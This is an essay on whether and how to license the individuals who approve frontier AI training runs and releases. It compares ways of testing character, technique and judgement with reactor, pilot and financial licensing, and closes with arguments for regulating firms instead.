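This would be far too much for most people who use AI at work. If a shop assistant asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement, a bad draft can do little harm, and the owner can read it before it goes in the window.

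## The case for judgement

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests had not settled whether the model could help someone with little training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The company could no longer rule out that the model crossed the danger threshold in its safety policy, so it released the model under stricter protections. The policy covered what to do in case of doubt, but staff had no formula for how much reassuring evidence would have removed the doubt, so they had to judge that themselves.

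Frontier developers have to make decisions for which the field has no agreed procedure, such as whether a warning sign is serious enough to stop a training run, or whether the evidence of safety is good enough for a release. An honest engineer with excellent examination marks could still decide badly. A licence should test for judgement if some people make these decisions reliably better than others and a board can identify those people. The second condition is the weak point in the argument.

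### Work that rules cannot settle

Aristotle called the ability to act well in particular cases *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. He observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good at geometry but do not seem to acquire practical wisdom, because it depends on familiarity with such cases, which takes years of experience.

The French sociologist Florent Champy (2018) applies the idea of practical wisdom to modern professions in *What Are the Issues of Focusing on Irreducible Uncertainties in Professional Work?*. The paper concerns cases so unusual and complex that a practitioner who automatically applied a rule, a routine or a scientific finding might do harm. Practical wisdom means using the available science, looking at every side of the case, and being ready to drop the standard solution. The practitioner then has to act partly on a guess, and even the most competent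 will sometimes guess wrong.

People who do such work also have to rank their aims. Champy's *The Sociology of Prudential Activities* gives the example of doctors, who balance a quick recovery against side effects, relapses, cost and public health. Aristotle wrote that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but doctors who accept this still disagree about which aim should give way when they cannot achieve them all. The engineer in the approval case has the same problem. Waiting for the seventh isolation check would protect outsiders from an escape during the test. But unless the firm also postponed the launch, it would release the model before anyone had seen the test results.

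Donald Schön made a related argument in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He compared professional work to a landscape with high, hard ground, where practitioners can apply research-based techniques, and a swamp of confusing problems that have no technical solution. He thought the problems people care about most are in the swamp. Schön was attacking a view he called technical rationality. *Clinical judgement and the medical profession* (Kienle and Kiene, 2011) explains that, on this view, practitioners hand their problems to outside scientists and apply the answers that come back.

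Schön thought that good practitioners experiment as they work, which he called reflection-in-action. In one of his examples, an architecture student cannot fit a school onto a sloping site. Her teacher advises her to impose a geometry on the slope, see what follows from it, and break it later if necessary. An engineer with a strange test result might similarly change one part of the test, see whether the result persists, and revise her idea of what it means. Schön also held that practitioners make many sound judgements by criteria they cannot state, which makes it hard to write an examination that tests judgement.

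In a 1970 study of French university hospitals, the sociologists Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille described professional work as a ratio of indeterminacy to technicality. *The ‘disenchantment’ of traditional acupuncturists in higher education* (Givati and Berlinsky, 2021) uses the ratio to study British acupuncture teachers. The technical part consists of codified knowledge that outsiders can inspect. The indeterminate part depends on experience and on the practitioner's personal and social qualities, and it tends towards secrecy. Neither part has a unit of measurement, so the ratio allows only rough comparisons between occupations. The ratio can also change. When acupuncturists moved their courses into universities, they had to write down what they knew, which exposed them to more criticism.

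Champy thinks that uncertainty explains why states protect some professions by law. Abbott says the most effective profession wins acceptance in the workplace within two or three years and from the public within ten to twenty, while legal protection takes twenty to fifty. Champy objects that a profession that has already convinced everyone does not need legal protection, and that many craftsmen manage without it. He relies instead on the usual argument for licensing, that clients lack information, and adds that this problem is worse when quality depends on judgement.

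This supports a licence for AI work, but a licensing board could have the same difficulty as the clients. *'It's complicated'* (Alvehus, Avnoon and Oliver, 2021) points out that an auditor who finds no errors does not know whether there were none or she missed them. Anyone who assesses the auditor by her results does not know either.

Assessors can avoid the difficulty by measuring something easier. Champy studied French competitions for public buildings in the 1980s and early 1990s, when juries discussed at length how to weigh a design's beauty against how well it would work. By the early 2000s, technical committees were measuring how far each design's floor areas departed from the brief, and juries deliberated for less time. An AI board might similarly come to count completed safety checks, especially if outsiders distrusted it, as Porter's theory would predict.

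### How assessors examine judgement

Medicine has the most developed form of supervised practice. In 2005 the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed dividing a doctor's job into "entrustable professional activities", such as admitting a patient or handing patients over at the end of a shift. For each activity, a trainee first watches, then acts with a supervisor in the room, then with one close at hand, then alone, and finally supervises others. Several supervisors record what they see, and a committee often decides when she moves up. Supervisors have to say whether they would leave her to do the task without them, rather than rate an abstract quality called judgement.

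One such activity in AI could be deciding whether to waive an isolation check. A newcomer would first watch experienced colleagues decide. Next, she would write down her own decision and reasons before hearing her supervisor's, so that she could not copy them. She would then make real decisions that the supervisor could reverse before the run began. Once she worked alone, someone would review a sample of her waivers.

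Teaching judgement takes supervisors who are better at the task than the trainee. Alvehus and colleagues describe how junior accountants develop by struggling with ambiguous problems that senior partners can solve easily. For some problems in frontier AI, there may be no such supervisor, because nobody has seen these problems before.

Simulation lets a board produce rare events on demand. Candidates could work through an invented launch week in which some warnings are real and others are false alarms. The board could also give them pairs of cases that differ in one fact. A good candidate's decision should change if that fact is whether a server can reach the internet, but not if it is how many journalists will attend the launch. But designers can include only the dangers they have thought of, and candidates in a simulation expect something to go wrong.

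A situational judgement test is cheaper. The candidate reads a short description of a problem and ranks several possible responses, and an examiner compares her ranking with one agreed by experienced practitioners. For about a decade Britain used such a test to help allocate medical graduates to their first hospital jobs. Under a simple scoring rule for five responses, a candidate starts with 20 points and loses one for each place that a response is out of position. If the practitioners' order is ABCDE and hers is BACDE, two responses are each one place out and she scores 18. If hers is EDCBA, she scores 8.

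The developers of these tests usually discard a question if the experts cannot agree on the answer. This makes the scoring fairer but removes the kind of problem that the case for judgement is about, a flaw that matters particularly for AI. Like Sharma's ethics courses, the tests also show only what a candidate knows.

Since May 2024 Oregon has let law graduates qualify through a portfolio instead of the usual bar examination. A candidate spends at least 675 hours doing legal work under a supervising lawyer. Her portfolio must include at least eight pieces of legal writing, and she must lead two client interviews or counselling sessions and two negotiations. The state's bar examiners grade the portfolio, so her employer does not have the final say. An AI licensing board could ask for eight approval decisions, each with the evidence the candidate had at the time. Oregon candidates remove clients'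 names from their portfolios, but a frontier developer might object to showing outsiders the technical details needed to understand a decision. The examiners would need a strict duty of confidentiality.

A board can also score forecasts, most simply with a measure devised by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950. The forecaster gives a probability for each event. Her penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Suppose an engineer gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first occurs:

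[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18

Someone who said 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. Nearly all of the engineer's penalty comes from her forecast of 0.7.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If she believes that the probability is *p* but states *f*, her expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so she does best by stating what she believes. A board would need far more than three forecasts, but it could collect hundreds on questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether a flaw will reappear after a repair. Forecasts test only part of judgement, because an engineer who correctly puts the risk of an escape at 2 per cent still has to decide whether that risk is too high.

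### When experience improves judgement

All these methods assume that experienced people have learned something worth copying. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career exposing errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied people with impressive intuitions, such as commanders of fire crews, began with opposite opinions on this. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they mostly agreed. A professional's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to offer valid clues and the person has had a good chance to learn them, through long practice with prompt and clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise require immediate and accurate feedback.

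Fire crews meet these conditions fairly well. A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses, and the commander soon learns whether he read them correctly. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. By contrast, the political scientist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein argue that the experts failed because large historical developments are too complex to predict.

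Only some of the work at a frontier developer gives quick, clear feedback. A test can show within hours whether a network lets traffic out, so an engineer can become very good at spotting suspicious configurations. She has much less chance to learn to tell whether an odd result in today's model foreshadows dangerous behaviour in next year's, because there are few past cases, the models keep changing, and she may never find out whether she was right.

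Some of the feedback is also one-sided. If she refuses to approve a run, nobody finds out whether the model would have escaped. If she approves it and nothing happens, she may conclude that she was right when she was only lucky. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

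Being good at one task does not make a person good at a similar one. Auditors may be skilled with hard data, such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein regard such uneven expertise as normal, and say that professionals and observers both struggle to see where a person's skill ends. This is a good reason to grant permission for one activity at a time, as ten Cate proposed, rather than for "AI safety" as a whole.

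Supporters of judgement can reply that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, while a release decision may take days of analysis. An engineer who distrusts her first impression can consult colleagues or hold a "premortem", a method devised by Klein. The team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member spends two minutes writing down the reasons. People find it easier to criticise a plan when they treat its failure as certain, and the exercise brings out doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. A board could check whether candidates know when to slow down and use such methods. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the licence more modest, because the board would certify that a person decides carefully without knowing whether those decisions turn out better.

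### Clean records

A board might hope to learn that from a candidate's record. For catastrophes this does not work, because even careless people rarely cause one. Suppose that one engineer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time she approves a run, and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. The probabilities that they get through 20 independent decisions without a disaster are

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

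Suppose one engineer makes a dangerous mistake in 1 per cent of her decisions to approve a frontier model, and another does so in 0.1 per cent. The first still has an 82 per cent chance of making 20 decisions without a mistake. If a licensing board starts out thinking a candidate is equally likely to be either type, 20 clean decisions should raise its confidence that she is the safer one only from 50 to about 55 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 325 clean decisions, and few people will ever approve that many frontier models.

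Scored forecasts do not solve this. Suppose each run carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, and one engineer forecasts that correctly while another always forecasts zero. After each run without a disaster, the second engineer gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the first gets 0.0001. Over 20 runs, the worse forecaster has an 82 per cent chance of scoring better, because that is the chance that no disaster happens.

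Near misses are more common than serious failures, so they provide more evidence of an engineer's judgement. Suppose a careless engineer has a near miss, such as a test model briefly reaching a server outside its network, in 20 per cent of her decisions, and a careful one in 5 per cent. Over 20 decisions, the careless engineer has about a 79 per cent chance of at least three near misses, and the careful one about 8 per cent. Airlines learn a great deal from near misses. But the method works only if engineers report them, and they have less reason to do so if the reports count against their licences. It also depends on engineers who avoid small failures avoiding large ones too, and a new kind of large failure might occur without smaller ones first.

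### How assessors go wrong

Supervised practice gives senior people power over who joins them. The indeterminate part of professional work, in Jamous and Peloille's sense, makes it easy for a supervisor to favour people like himself, and a newcomer he dislikes may find it hard to prove him wrong. There are few frontier developers, so one bad reference could end a career. Employers also have an interest in promoting engineers who approve things quickly. Oregon's separation of supervisor and examiner is the best available protection. Examiners could grade written decisions without knowing who made them or for which firm.

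Examiners may also reward the wrong skill. *Doctors that "doctor" sickness certificates*, a study of Swedish general practitioners, distinguishes practical wisdom about a patient from the cunning that doctors develop to get round official controls. An engineer who has learned which phrases get a waiver past an auditor could put together an impressive portfolio. Supervisors who watched her work would be more likely to notice that kind of cunning than someone who read the portfolio.

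Many supervisors will not fail anyone. Nancy Dudek and colleagues (2005) interviewed 21 clinical supervisors in Ottawa, who generally believed they could recognise a poor trainee. They passed some anyway, because they had not kept written evidence, did not know what to record, expected an appeal, or had no extra training to offer. Staged permission helps a little, because it is easier to tell a trainee that she will stay at her present stage for another three months than to tell her that she has failed. If a committee makes the final decision, the supervisor only has to describe what he saw.

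Assessors disagree with one another, and a single assessor may judge the same evidence differently at different times. Kahneman and Klein report a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the evidence. On new cases, the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied the clinician's own method consistently. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he understood each one, even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

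A board can reduce random disagreement by averaging ratings from more assessors. If two supervisors' ratings of the same trainees correlate at only 0.3, the formula used earlier for children's honesty gives a correlation of about 0.77 between the average of eight supervisors' ratings and the average of another eight. Averaging does not remove a prejudice that all the supervisors share, and a small firm may not have eight people who know the candidate's work.

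Hindsight causes the most trouble after an accident. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of real cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. An AI board would be under even more pressure to blame someone after a disaster. Yet an engineer whose decisions each carry only a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster still has a 2 per cent chance of at least one in 20 decisions, so a board that oversees hundreds of careful people will eventually hold disciplinary hearings for some of them. To limit hindsight bias, the board could give reviewers the record that the engineer wrote before the run, hide the outcome, and mix her case with others that ended well.

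### The overseer of a deployed system

A nurse who oversees an AI system for sorting emergency patients is better placed to develop judgement than a frontier developer. Symptoms are valid clues, and she often learns within hours whether a patient has got worse. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then turned these signs into a training course, which made at least part of the nurses' judgement a technique that others could learn.

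But the nurse may know patients well and barely know the system, and much of her job is deciding when to trust it. A review cited by Kahneman and Klein covered 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with a formula or other mechanical method. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. If the nurse overrules the system's ranking whenever she disagrees with it, she could easily make it worse. She has most to add when she can see something the system has no data on, such as a patient in the waiting room who has stopped answering his wife, or when conditions have changed since its developers trained it.

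She may also stop looking because of automation bias, so a hospital that tested her only at the end of her training would probably overestimate her. It would learn more by watching her on an ordinary night shift six months later.

The hospital could extend her authority in stages. At first she would recommend changes to a senior nurse. Then she could move patients up the list on her own, since a mistake would usually make other patients wait a little longer. Permission to move patients down would come later, because that is riskier and could delay urgent treatment. Permission to suspend the whole system would come last. The hospital would also have to check what happened to the patients she moved up, including those who turned out to be fine. If it reviewed only the patients who had waited too long, she would soon learn to move everyone up.

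## The case for combining all three

Supporters of a combined licence argue that character, technique and judgement each prevent failures that the other two do not. For example, a skilled engineer who is willing to lie may be more dangerous than an unskilled one, because she knows which log entries nobody will check. In the approval case, a lapse in any of the three could let a model reach the internet.

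The work may need character, technique and judgement, but a licensing board also needs tests that can detect them. A character test that passed 90 per cent of honest applicants and 90 per cent of dishonest ones would turn away a tenth of the honest applicants without reducing the share of dishonest people among those who passed. The regulators of American reactors, American airlines and British banks already check more than one of these qualities, with mixed results.

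### Reactor operators

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987) requires each person who works the controls of today's nuclear power reactors to hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Applicants must be in good enough health and pass a written examination and an operating test.

An operator's written exam has 75 questions, on subjects from reactor physics to emergency procedures. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer 25 more, on tasks such as assessing the plant's state and choosing the right procedure. According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, the pass mark is 80 per cent overall, and senior operators must also score 70 per cent on their extra questions.

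In the operating test, examiners walk the candidate through the plant and then usually watch her in a simulator. She has to respond to alarms, control the reactor in an emergency and work as part of a team. A senior operator must also know when she is responsible for deciding whether to activate the emergency plan. The test therefore covers some judgement, though much of it is about which written procedure applies.

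The licence covers only the plant named in it. It lasts six years and ends early if the operator leaves her employer. She must pass an operating test every year and take a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. She must also see a doctor every two years and work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. If she works fewer shifts, she has to spend 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague before she can work alone again.

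None of these tests measures her honesty. A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, requires "high assurance" that anyone who enters sensitive areas without an escort is trustworthy and reliable. The plant, not the NRC, makes this decision. It checks the person's last three years of employment, credit history and criminal record, and speaks to referees from outside her family. Everyone takes a psychological test, and operators also have an interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist.

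The checks continue after an operator starts work. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and a supervisor reviews each person every year. The plant repeats operators' criminal and credit checks at least every three years and their psychological assessment every five. Much of this is meant to prevent sabotage. Like a security clearance, these checks may not reveal whether an operator would admit to her own mistake.

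These requirements may soon change. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reports that in June the NRC proposed replacing detailed security rules, including those on access, with broader performance criteria.

Even this long-established system has some faulty tests. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) audited 14 examinations and found flaws in nine of the 96 questions on basic reactor science. One question asked what a control-room display would show if a temperature sensor's circuit broke, but the question was wrong about how that plant's sensors behaved. Two simulator tasks that the examiners had marked as critical were impossible to fail. In one, the crew had to complete the task before they could reach the point that counted as failure. The NRC concluded that the examinations were still valid.

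### Airline pilots

American airline pilots need an airline transport pilot certificate, which is in effect a licence. *Eligibility requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires applicants for the usual aeroplane version to finish an approved training course before the knowledge test and to have enough flying experience before the practical test, in which an examiner assesses their flying. The usual minimum is 1,500 hours. Military pilots and some aviation graduates can qualify with fewer, but the rule reprinted by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network limits when they may act as captain.

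The applicant must also "be of good moral character". An early rule of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American aviation, used almost the same words. In practice the check is narrow. Under Federal Aviation Administration guidance, inspectors should ask whether the applicant has a felony conviction and, if so, inquire further.

The history of the flight-hours requirement gives reason to doubt that it tests judgement, although pilots do meet unexpected problems as they gain experience. In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to a warning that the aircraft was about to stall by pulling the nose up, when he should have lowered it. Congress then required airline co-pilots to hold the same certificate as captains, which for most of them meant 1,500 hours, even though both pilots on the Colgan flight already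 had more than that.

The captain's record may have been a better warning, because he had failed several flight tests before passing them on later attempts. Colgan did not know about all of these failures. The same Act required the aviation regulator to set up a database of pilots' records that airlines must consult before hiring. A record of failed tests gives some evidence of whether a pilot learned what his hours of flying gave him the chance to learn.

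In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot whose flying skills were good enough for the job deliberately flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment a few weeks earlier, but the co-pilot hid this from the airline, and none of the doctors who had treated him told the authorities. No test of technique would have found the danger, and the medical check depended on his telling the truth.

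### Senior managers in British finance

The British regime that Turner and Goodman took as their model began with banks in March 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped blame for the 2008 financial crisis because responsibility was collective.

Before someone takes a senior post, the firm must get approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), or both. The regulators consider the person's honesty, integrity and reputation; their competence and capability; and their financial soundness. The last covers matters such as bankruptcy and unpaid court judgments, but having little money does not count against an applicant.

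Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the statement covers, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but it moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime began.

Staff below this level who could do significant harm need a certificate from their firm instead of approval from a regulator. The firm must ask for references covering the previous six years when it hires them, and assess their fitness at least once a year. This group includes people who approve the use of trading algorithms, probably the closest existing parallel to an engineer who approves the release of an AI model.

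Regulators have penalised few senior managers under the regime, but three of the cases concern different kinds of failure:

- In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint. They found a lack of due skill, care and diligence, but no lack of integrity, and he kept his job.
- In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, formerly chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not made sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts.
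- In 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's decision to ban Staley from senior posts and set a fine of about £1.1 million. It found that he had lacked integrity when he approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Both men had passed the regime's entry checks or come into it from an approved post. The penalties therefore show what the regime can do after a failure but are weak evidence that it selects the right people. The named responsibilities may still have changed how managers behave. In a survey for a PRA evaluation in 2020, about 95 per cent of firms reported a positive effect on behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer.

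In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's burden on firms. The Treasury suggested taking the certification rules out of statute, which requires new legislation, so that the regulators could replace them with lighter ones. It also suggested reducing the number of posts that need advance approval, and wanted decisions within two months instead of three. The regulators proposed giving firms more time to apply when a manager leaves suddenly, and planned to settle their first changes in 2026.

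### Two ways to combine the results

A board that uses several tests can require applicants to pass every one, or it can let strengths offset weaknesses.

Suppose that each of three tests passes 90 per cent of fit applicants and 30 per cent of unfit ones. If the results are independent, the shares that pass all three are

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73 per cent of fit applicants

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 2.7 per cent of unfit applicants

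If 100 of 1,000 applicants are unfit, a single test would pass 810 fit people and 30 unfit ones. Requiring all three would pass 656 fit people and about three unfit ones. The second and third tests would therefore keep out 27 more unfit people, but also 154 more fit ones. That may be worthwhile if one unfit person could cause a disaster, but not if the work is routine or qualified people are scarce.

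The alternative is to average the scores. An engineer who scored 95 for technique, 85 for judgement and 30 for honesty would have an average of 70. With a pass mark of 70, she would get a licence, while a colleague who scored 65 on everything would not. The one real advantage of averaging is that a single unlucky result matters less.

Reactor licensing lets candidates offset some weaknesses but not others. Within the written paper, they can make up for weak answers on one subject with strong answers on another. But senior operators must also score 70 per cent on the 25 senior questions, which means getting at least 18 right. Without that rule, someone who got all 75 ordinary questions right would need only five of the senior ones to reach the overall pass mark of 80. No mark on the written paper can make up for failing the operating test or losing access to the plant.

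An AI board could sensibly do the same. An engineer's knowledge of statistics might offset a weaker grasp of network security if they work with network specialists. But skill should not offset a forged test result, because the public would rely on the engineer's reports.

### When the tests overlap

The figure of 2.7 per cent depends on two assumptions that are unlikely to hold. One is that each test has a good chance of catching every unfit person. But the case for combining the tests assumes that each finds a fault the others miss. A dishonest but otherwise excellent applicant, for example, would do as well as anyone on the tests of technique and judgement.

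| Applicant | Passes character test | Passes technique test | Passes judgement test | Passes all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Unfit in every way | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| Dishonest but otherwise fit | 30% | 90% | 90% | 24% |

About 24 per cent of people who lack only character, only technique or only judgement would get a licence, roughly nine times the first estimate. Combining the tests would still help a good deal. If unfit applicants were divided equally among the three faults, a character test alone would pass 70 per cent of them, and all three tests together would pass 24 per cent.

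The other assumption is independence. Results are correlated if people who pass one test are more likely than others to pass the next. Suppose a quarter of unfit applicants are plausible people who interview well and know what examiners want to hear, so each test passes 90 per cent of them. If each test passes only 10 per cent of the rest, the average for unfit applicants is still 30 per cent. But the share that passes all three is now

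0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³ ≈ 18 per cent

If the tests are so closely correlated that everyone who passes one passes all three, the second and third add nothing. Correlation also means that fewer fit applicants fail overall, because the same people tend to fail each test. Between 73 and 90 per cent of fit applicants would pass all three, depending on the strength of the correlation.

A board can reduce the overlap between its assessments of character, technique and judgement by using different kinds of evidence. Three interviews with the same panel would probably repeat the panel's first impression. A marked practical test, references from former colleagues and six months of supervised decisions would be less likely to share the same mistakes.

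### What to check and when

The order of the tests affects their cost. In the earlier example, the first test removes 160 of the 1,000 applicants. Starting with a cheap knowledge test would save 640 hours of assessors' time if each simulator session takes an assessor four hours. The board should also check early for any fact that would disqualify an applicant whatever her scores, such as a proven case of falsifying safety records.

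Reactor trainees may work the controls before they have a licence, as long as a licensed operator is present and directing them. They must make at least five significant changes to the reactor or its simulator before they apply. Those who fail the examination can apply again after two months, after six months if they fail a second time, and after two years for each later failure. Each time, they must describe their extra training. These rules partly prevent weak candidates from retaking the examination until they pass by luck.

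Entry tests cannot show how people will work after years in the job. In December 2022, licensed operators at an American reactor withdrew the control rods too far during a start-up and exceeded a limit in the plant's procedures. The plant concluded that they had not monitored enough of their instruments, and it responded with training and closer oversight. That was reasonable, since the operators had already proved that they knew the theory.

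For the same reason, the NRC considers an operator's record, including any reprimands or notices of violation, when she applies to renew her licence. An AI board could likewise consider an engineer's waivers at renewal. It could also borrow the rule on minimum shifts, so that an engineer who had not approved a run for several months would make her next few decisions with a colleague.

More training does little to stop an operator from deliberately lying. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke a licence for a false statement, a wilful violation or conduct that endangers the plant. American nuclear plants also share records of people who have lost access, and British financial firms must disclose serious misconduct in references. AI firms have no such system, so an engineer dismissed for faking a test could probably find similar work at a rival that didn't know why she left.

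### How combined licences fail

Several tests take more work than one. Between June 2022 and June 2024 the NRC gave 74 initial examinations to 883 people, or about 12 at a time. Staff spent up to 283 hours developing most of them, or as much as 24 hours per candidate. An examination for people who approve frontier models might have just as few candidates and need rewriting more often. Delay can also create risks, because an essential post may stay empty, or an unassessed deputy may fill it, while a regulator decides.

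Tests that produce a clear number tend to displace the others. In aviation, the knowledge test has a published syllabus and the flight hours have an exact minimum, while "good moral character" is now mostly a question about felonies. Nuclear licensing is a milder case. The NRC used to expect trainees to spend three months as an extra person on shift, but in 2022 it dropped the fixed period and let plants determine how much time their trainees needed. One plant then cut the time to six weeks, and NRC staff could not tell without more documents whether it had properly justified the change. They noticed no other reduction in the 52 examinations held between January 2023 and June 2024, so supervised practice has mostly survived.

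Responsibility can also become too diffuse. The NRC judges whether an operator is competent, a doctor judges her health, and the plant decides whether to trust her. Each may assume that another would notice a serious problem. The access rule reduces this risk by requiring one official at the plant to evaluate all the information on her trustworthiness before letting her in. An AI board could likewise name one member to read an applicant's whole file, including results that passed by a narrow margin, and take responsibility for the decision.

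### What AI could borrow

Reactor and pilot licensing rely heavily on realistic simulators. When trainees use a simulator to meet the NRC's experience requirement, it must model the plant's most recent load of fuel, and the plant must keep testing whether it behaves like the real reactor. An AI licensing board could copy a sealed network just as faithfully, but not the behaviour of a model that nobody has trained yet.

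Stable procedures matter as well. An examiner in a control room can mark a task as critical because the emergency procedures call for it, and can often say in advance what counts as failure. A frontier developer may rewrite its procedures several times a year, and procedures may differ considerably from firm to firm. A licence could cover only one firm's system, as a reactor licence covers one plant, but the engineer would then have to requalify whenever the system changed substantially.

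The NRC also bases some examination questions on reports of earlier incidents, and pilots' training uses decades of accident investigations. The public record of AI incidents is much shorter, so an examiner could invent scenarios but would have less evidence about which mistakes are common and which lead to serious harm.

British financial regulation depends less on technical tests. A firm can name the person responsible for each release, ask that person's previous employers for references and review their fitness every year without a simulator. These measures could start while the technical tests were still under development. They would tell the public who was responsible for a decision, but would give much less assurance that the person could make it well.

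Regulators may also need to test individuals less where engineers can make the equipment safer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a new set of optional rules for reactor builders on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). One of them, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Generally licensed reactor operators*, automatically licenses anyone whose job may involve working the controls at certain plants. To qualify, a plant's design must meet the five criteria in the code's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. The company that runs the plant remains responsible for training and examination programmes, and the NRC can still suspend an individual operator.

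An AI firm could make a similar change by building a test system that will not start a run until all seven isolation checks pass. The engineer in the approval case would then have no waiver to sign, and her manager would gain nothing by standing at her desk. Somebody would still have to verify that the seven checks were enough and that nobody at the firm could switch the block off.

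## The case against licensing individuals

In the approval case, the engineer's firm chose the launch date, the size of the safety team and the rule that lets her waive a check. Some critics of licensing therefore conclude that the law should regulate the firm. Others object to licences of any kind, because they expect established practitioners to use them against newcomers. These objections can conflict, since a strict licence for firms would put the duty on whoever sets the deadlines but might also protect the few companies able to get one.

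### Regulating the firm

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that AI rules should apply to large developers because of what those companies are and do. Their sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

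Those who would regulate companies according to their spending are mainly arguing against rules that apply to a model once its training uses a certain amount of computing. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly below the threshold. A company's spending changes more slowly than its methods, and legislators can follow it more easily.

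Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A developer might guard an algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI firms with banks, where a failure of process can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become more dangerous because of something their maker does after they leave the factory.

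They list possible duties for such firms without endorsing any. The lightest is to disclose risks and tests regularly. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with a licence for each site and constant inspection. Only that last version is clearly an entity licence, since a firm with disclosure duties can train a model without asking permission. Nuclear regulation also covers individual operators, so a strict enough regime for firms would bring back checks on individuals.

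Ball and Ramakrishnan explain why a firm makes a better target for regulation than a model, but they never compare firms with individuals. They also admit that their approach would miss dangerous systems built by smaller developers if powerful capabilities spread widely.

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) notes that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and that many of these sets of principles resembled codes for individual professionals. He thinks this directs attention to unethical people and away from unethical organisations and business models. Large teams build AI systems, and investigators can rarely trace a fault to one member. He writes that developers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them".

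Yet Mittelstadt also proposes licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. He finds it odd that states license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgement. His two proposals are compatible. He cites a meta-analysis that found a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture. A licensing board could threaten an engineer's career, but only her employer could make the code part of her daily work.

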